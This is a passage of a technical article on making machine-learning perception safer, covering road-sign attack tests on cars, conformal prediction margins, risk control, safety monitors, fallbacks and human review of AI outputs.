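| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three drives and the other 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between models. Neither successful combination worked on speed-limit signs, even on the car that failed.

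Three drives per combination are too few to show that an attack doesn't work, since one that succeeds one time in five would fail all three about half the time. The researchers also drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park, which gave the cameras far more time to read each sign than they would have on a road. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but they based this on the total sales of five brands, whose other models may use different systems.

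### Cars that remember signs

To test for memory, Wang, Xie and colleagues displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, although a typical tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose the car has n chances to read a sign, and an attack fools it with probability p each time. If the chances are independent, then

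probability of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

probability of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time keeps it hidden throughout in only 35 per cent of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear 10 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 65 per cent of approaches. If the chances are closely linked, as they may be in steady light, having ten of them changes the success rates less. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some published hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less once they accounted for the system's memory, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

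This does not establish that memory protected the cars in the road tests. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which remembered stop signs. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones may explain as much of the low success rate as memory does.

A remembered position is also of limited use for anything that moves. A stop sign will still be in the same place a second later, but a pedestrian may have stepped into the road. Even the memory of a real sign can become outdated, such as when a school crossing guard lowers a hand-held stop sign and the car continues to treat it as present. In an app that translates road signs for tourists, the same memory would at worst leave an old translation on the screen.

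Tests of a car with sign memory should therefore treat the two attacks differently. For hidden signs, engineers need to know whether the car reads the sign at least once in time to brake. A single false reading of an invented sign can make the car stop in moving traffic.

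## Matching safeguards to the output

Most safeguards work against some errors and not others, so the choice depends on the kind of output. Remembering road signs, for example, makes a car harder to fool with a hidden sign but easier to fool with a fake one. Engineers can have the model produce a less dangerous output, bound the error, monitor the model and switch to a fallback, or have a person check the result.

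### A less dangerous output

Engineers can sometimes remove a type of error by asking the model for less.

| Usual output | Alternative | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" or "healthy" | Patients ranked by risk, for a doctor | The model dismisses nobody by itself | The doctor's time |
| 30 metres | 27 to 33 metres | The planner can brake for the near end | The car often brakes earlier than it needs to |
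| Named objects | Mask of every obstacle | A wrong name can't mislead the planner | Less basis for predicting movement |
| Free text | Sentences that experts have approved | No invented sentences | No sentence for an unforeseen case |

Rankings and intervals can still fail as alternatives. Suppose a hospital ranks 1,000 patients and a doctor has time to examine 100. Nobody examines the patient in 101st place, so the ranking works like a threshold that depends on staffing instead of harm. An interval doesn't help if a planner uses only its midpoint.

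An obstacle mask would have avoided one fault in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. A mask can also include a fallen box that fits none of the detector's classes. But it may not distinguish a pedestrian at the kerb, who could step into the road, from a litter bin. Engineers can use both outputs, predicting movement from the named objects and rejecting any path that crosses an obstacle in the mask.

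Restricting a system to approved text turns generation into classification, which makes errors easier to count. If a pharmacy's software chooses from 40 approved warnings, it can't invent a dose. It can still choose the wrong warning or leave one out, and a patient with an unusual combination of drugs may need a warning that nobody has written. The same restriction would prevent little harm in a party invitation and would make the text dull.

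A classifier can also return a broader label when it is unsure, such as "dog" instead of a breed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a large collection of photographs. The method starts from the most likely label and moves up a tree of categories until the labels under the current category have a high enough total score. In a car, the label "stop or give way" is safe if the car always stops in response, though some stops will be unnecessary.

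### A margin from 99 cases

When a system does need a precise output, engineers can add a margin for error. Split conformal prediction sets the margin from the model's errors on cases with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how it works with any trained model. With 99 cases and a target of 90 per cent coverage, meaning that the output should contain the truth nine times out of ten, the steps are:

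1. Collect 99 calibration cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on them and measure each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin.
4. Apply this margin to every new prediction.

The general rule for n cases and a permitted failure rate α is to take the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. For 90 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

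Suppose the 90th smallest error in a car's distance estimates is 3 metres. An estimate of 30 metres then becomes an interval from 27 to 33 metres. If only overestimates are dangerous, engineers can instead sort the errors by predicted distance minus true distance. If the 90th smallest of these is 2 metres, the car can treat the obstacle as at least 28 metres away, with the same 90 per cent coverage.

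The calibration cases must be ones the model was not trained on. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that a model's errors are often smaller on its training data than on new cases, so a margin based on them can cover far fewer cases than intended. They also note that a better model generally gives shorter intervals. A poor model can have the same coverage, but its intervals may be too wide to use.

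Conformal prediction needs many cases to achieve high coverage. With 99 cases, engineers can reach 99 per cent by using the largest error as the margin. For 99.9 per cent they need at least 999 cases, and for a failure rate of one in a billion they need about a billion. Conformal prediction can therefore make ordinary errors manageable, but it can't by itself make machine learning as reliable as critical equipment.

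The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of any one margin typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. More cases reduce this variation.

### The form of the margin in each task

For other tasks, engineers need a different measure of error. In the table, q is the 90th smallest error.

| Task type | Error in a calibration case | Output with the margin |
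|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1 minus the score of the true label | Every label with a score of at least 1 − q |
| Detection | Pixels by which the real object extends furthest beyond its box | Box enlarged by q pixels on each side |
| Regression | Distance between the prediction and the truth | Interval of q on either side of the prediction |
| Segmentation | Layers of pixels that the mask needs to cover the true region | Mask with q layers added |
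| Generation | Highest support score of any unsupported sentence | Only the sentences that score above q |

A set of labels can have the promised coverage and still omit the label that matters most. In the classification example, the dirty road sign scored 0.85 for "priority road", 0.10 for "stop" and 0.05 for "give way". If q is 0.85, the set includes only labels that score at least 0.15, so it contains "priority road" alone, even though stopping was the best choice given how bad each error would be. Coverage counts all errors equally, so engineers need either much higher coverage for signs that are dangerous to miss or the calculation from that example, which accounts for how bad each error would be.

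For regression, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version whose interval width varies by case. The model predicts a low and a high quantile, and calibration moves both ends by the same amount. Suppose a glucose model predicts a range of 75 to 110 mg/dL and calibration adds 8 at each end. Unlike a single reading of 90, the new range of 67 to 118 includes dangerously low values, so the wearer has a reason to do a finger-prick test.

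All four sides of a box must be far enough out, so *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted failure rate among them. For the whole box to be covered 90 per cent of the time, each side is allowed a failure rate of 2.5 per cent, which means using the 98th smallest of 99 errors for that side.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) combines three safeguards. It calibrates the threshold for keeping a box, then enlarges the remaining boxes and gives each one a set of possible labels. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) repeated four of the earlier paper's tests on everyday photographs with 80 object classes. In one test, the boxes grew by a factor of only 1.3, but each had about 41 possible labels. In another, the boxes had fewer than one label on average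 but grew by a factor of almost 18. The main difference between the two tests was whether the method matched real objects to predicted boxes by position or by label, although other settings differed too. Both outputs roughly met their error targets, but neither would be much use to a car's planner.

The original boxes were larger than those in the repeated tests, most likely, according to Taylor and colleagues, because a fault in the original software put boxes in the wrong place. The published location errors still stayed within their 5 per cent budget because calibration compensated with larger margins. A team should therefore check the size of the margins as well as the coverage, since a large margin can hide a broken detector.

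For segmentation, *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) describes a method that adds layers of neighbouring pixels to the predicted mask until it is large enough. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) tested this method on outlines of farm fields, where a 2-pixel margin was enough to contain the true field 80 per cent of the time. Because a margin can only enlarge the model's original shape, the 2026 paper proposes returning several candidate masks instead, which a person or another system must then choose between.

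The margin must also be in the safe direction. Adding pixels to an obstacle's mask makes a car keep further away, but adding them to the road mask could send the car onto the pavement, so engineers should shrink the road mask instead. In a video call, adding pixels to the speaker's mask stops the blur from cutting into a shoulder but leaves a thin strip of the room visible.

Generated text needs a score for how well the source supports each sentence. Engineers could then filter clinical notes by deleting every sentence that scores at or below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they could find the highest score given to an unsupported sentence in each of 99 notes, then take the 90th smallest of these scores. On average, 90 per cent of new notes would then contain no unsupported sentence after filtering. The filter would also delete some true sentences, such as a mention of an allergy that the patient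 described in unusual words, so it could reduce fabrications while increasing omissions.

### Limiting the share of missed pixels

An interval either contains the truth or doesn't, but a mask can miss 2 per cent of a tumour or 60 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended conformal prediction to limit the average size of such a loss. Their method, conformal risk control, chooses the least cautious setting for which

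(n / (n + 1)) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average loss over the n calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. For missed pixels, the loss is the share of the true region that the mask leaves out, so B is 1. With 99 cases and a target of 5 per cent,

0.99 × R + 0.01 ≤ 0.05

so R must be no more than about 4.04 per cent. The extra 0.01 allows for the possibility that the model misses the next tumour completely. Engineers lower the threshold for labelling a pixel "tumour" until the calibration average is small enough. With fewer than 19 cases, the allowance alone would exceed 5 per cent, so no setting could meet the target.

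Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The target for the average share of missed pixels was 10 per cent, and the result over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent.

However, an average loss of 4.04 per cent can come from very different errors. The model might miss a thin strip of every tumour, which a radiotherapy planner's usual margin could cover. It might also outline 95 of 99 tumours perfectly and miss the other 4 completely. The mask that omitted a patient's small second tumour would meet the target, since it missed only 3 per cent of that patient's tumour voxels. A team that cares about whole lesions should therefore use the share of missed lesions as the loss.

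The basic method also requires a loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Missed pixels meet this requirement, because enlarging the mask can't make it miss more of the tumour. But the share of the mask that is healthy tissue can rise or fall as the mask grows, depending on whether the added pixels are healthy tissue or tumour. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses of this kind, including false discoveries and IoU in tumour segmentation.

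Missing fewer polyp pixels usually means marking more healthy tissue as polyp. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduces this error by training the network to account for the later calibration, and reports false positive rates 23 to 42 per cent lower on average for polyps. In software that cuts people out of holiday photographs, a user can see and erase any extra pixels, so there is little reason to calibrate the threshold this carefully.

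### Night, fog and undetected objects

All these guarantees hold on average across cases. As with the forecast of blood for surgery, an interval can be right 90 per cent of the time overall but far less often in some conditions, such as at night. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give useful coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

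Engineers can calibrate separately for groups such as day and night if each group has enough cases and the car can identify which group applies. Segmentation can involve so many possible groups that *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead controls the average of the groups' risks. This gives rare groups the same weight as common ones, but good results in some groups can still offset a bad result in another.

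Taylor and colleagues measured how bad conditions affect a detector's guarantee. They chose thresholds so that the detector would miss, on average, no more than 20 per cent of the objects in a picture, then tested those thresholds on two sets of road scenes, DAWN and BDD100K.

| Test | Conditions used for calibration | Average share missed | False alarms per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25.1% | Not reported |
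| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | Night | Within 20% | 43–117 |

Separate calibration restored the guarantee at night but produced 117 false alarms in every picture, too many for path planning because the car would seldom find a clear path. Taylor and colleagues also found that their software could not reliably recognise fog from the camera picture, so a car might not switch thresholds when it should.

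As an alternative, Taylor and colleagues let the user choose how many false alarms, λ, to accept for each avoided miss. The system then keeps a box when the probability that it contains a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the formula from classification, with a miss λ times as bad as a false alarm. It depends on accurate probabilities, and fog affected those too. When λ was 10, the cutoff was 9.1 per cent, but in DAWN fog 17 per cent of the boxes near the cutoff contained real objects, so the system would discard some boxes worth keeping. The tests were unfinished, including one that would add a guarantee to this method.

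Between 11 and 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even at the lowest threshold, so no threshold could bring the miss rate down to 5 per cent. Enlarging the boxes would not help, because a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge. Similarly, if a mask is empty, the software has nothing to add pixels to. Only another source of information, such as radar, can recover these objects.

### Monitors and the whole vehicle

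A monitor runs beside the model and raises an alarm when the output seems unreliable. For example, it might check whether a camera picture has enough contrast or whether boxes move plausibly from one frame to the next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for judging one:

- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes.
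- Residual hazard is the hazard that remains.
- Availability cost is how much of its job the system can no longer do because of the monitor.

A label is right or wrong, so evaluators can count how many wrong labels a monitor catches. Guerin and colleagues did this for two monitors on a simple image classifier. One caught 57 per cent of the wrong labels but also rejected 45 per cent of the right ones. The other rejected 23 per cent of each, no better than rejecting images at random. They chose the monitors to demonstrate the measures, not to perform well, but the second result shows why evaluators also need to count the right labels a monitor rejects.

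Detection and segmentation outputs can be partly wrong. A detector can find three pedestrians and miss a fourth, and the danger depends on whether the fourth is on the pavement or in front of the car. Guerin and colleagues therefore evaluated two more monitors both by counting errors in the model's output and by tracing the effect on the vehicle. The table shows the share of the hazard that each monitor removed.

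| Use | Counting model errors | Following the effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Car braking for a pedestrian | 76% | 50% |
| Drone choosing an emergency landing site | 81% | 34% |

The car test consisted of 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke or noise affected the image. Without the monitor, about 15 per cent of the drives ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. But it also reduced the time the car spent moving by 80 per cent, far more than the 6.5 per cent loss of availability estimated by counting errors image by image. A reduction that large would make a car unusable, though the simulation probably exaggerated it because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive.

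The drone used segmentation to find a landing site without roads or buildings. The monitor then examined each site at higher resolution and rejected any that appeared to contain either. If no site remained, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The monitor looked very effective when judged only by the unsafe sites it rejected, but it sometimes rejected a safe site when no other was left. The drone could then drift down onto a road that it would have avoided without the monitor.

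### Whether a safe fallback exists

A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safer after an alarm.

| Task type and use | Possible fallback | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: breast screening | Another radiologist reads the examination | Reading time |
| Detection: city driving | The car slows down or stops | Delay, and possibly a collision from behind |
| Regression: glucose monitoring | The wearer does a finger-prick test | A minute and a drop of blood |
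| Segmentation: radiotherapy | A specialist draws the outline by hand | Most of an hour |
| Segmentation: drone landing | Parachute | Possibly losing the only safe site |
| Generation: clinical note | The doctor writes the note | The doctor's time |
| Generation: driving path | The car follows a simple stopping path | A needless stop |

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how often the system makes a prediction. A monitor that raises one false alarm in 10,000 pictures would add one reading for every 10,000 examinations in breast screening. With a car camera that takes ten pictures a second, the same monitor would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car stops, but the delay leaves less time for braking.

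The fallback must not depend on the component whose failure raised the alarm. If mud covers a car's camera and the car uses that camera to find a place to pull over, it may stop in a cycle lane. Stopping is also not always safe, since a car that stops on a motorway or a level crossing may be hit by another vehicle or a train.

A model can also have a reject option, which lets it decline to answer. If a wrong label does 20 times as much harm as the delay from asking a person, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 20. Suppose a classifier would mislabel 50 of 1,000 pictures, and it declines 200, including 40 of those 50. It then mislabels 10 of the remaining 800, which lowers its error rate from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. But the people who review the other 200 get the hardest cases and will make mistakes too.

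The reject option suits classification best, because the system can withhold a single label and leave everything else unchanged. It doesn't help when a detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no detection to withhold. A language model can decline to write a note, but if it omits only the doubtful sentences, the note may look complete when it isn't. These limits matter little in a photo app, which can leave doubtful pictures unsorted.

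### What a reviewer can check

Human review is often the final safeguard, but the work differs with the output.

| Output | How a person checks it | Error that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| "No cancer" | Reads the whole image again | A cancer in an image the model cleared |
| Marked spot on an image | Looks closely at the spot | Another cancer elsewhere |
| Outline of a tumour | Follows the edge through the scan | A tumour with no outline |
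| Page of text | Compares it with memory or a recording | Something missing from the page |

A marked spot is the easiest type of output to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

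People are much worse at rejecting a wrong label. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but not good evidence of how often they do so in a clinic.

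An AI system's failure to mark a cancer can mislead reviewers too. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they saw the AI's output. If an AI system missed 20 of 100 cancers, a safety analysis based on the readers' unaided performance would predict that they also miss about 6 of those 20. With the AI's output, they would miss about 12. The study was small and used an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that engineers should not treat the model and its reviewer as independent safeguards.

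There is less evidence about outlines. None of the nine main studies Sánchez appraises covers them. A doctor can easily check a drawn outline against the scan but may not notice when one is missing, as with the patient's small second tumour.

Text is probably the hardest output to check. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. In one trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with GPT-4 evidently did not make full use of its correct advice. In another trial, deliberate errors in a language model's suggestions worsened the reasoning of doctors with 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no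 untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

Changing the order of work may help. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, warn that a radiologist who sees a low AI score may discount their own suspicion. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read each examination without the AI's marks before looking at it with them. This gives radiologists a chance to form an independent opinion, but it reduces the time the AI can save. When the output is text, a doctor could write down the main diagnosis and any drug allergies before opening the draft note, then check that the note includes both.

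Explanations are a less certain safeguard. Software can highlight the part of an image that influenced a label, or write reasons for a diagnosis, but Sánchez notes that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A convincing explanation could make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Reviewers may also lose some of the skill that makes them useful as a fallback. When working without AI, experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or working conditions may also have changed, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. A hospital that relies on its doctors when the software fails should still test how well they work without it.

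Teams can test their review process by adding known errors to a sample of outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. These errors should include omissions as well as incorrect content, and the team must remove them all before the outputs reach a patient. For a party invitation, it is enough for the host to check the date and address once before sending it.
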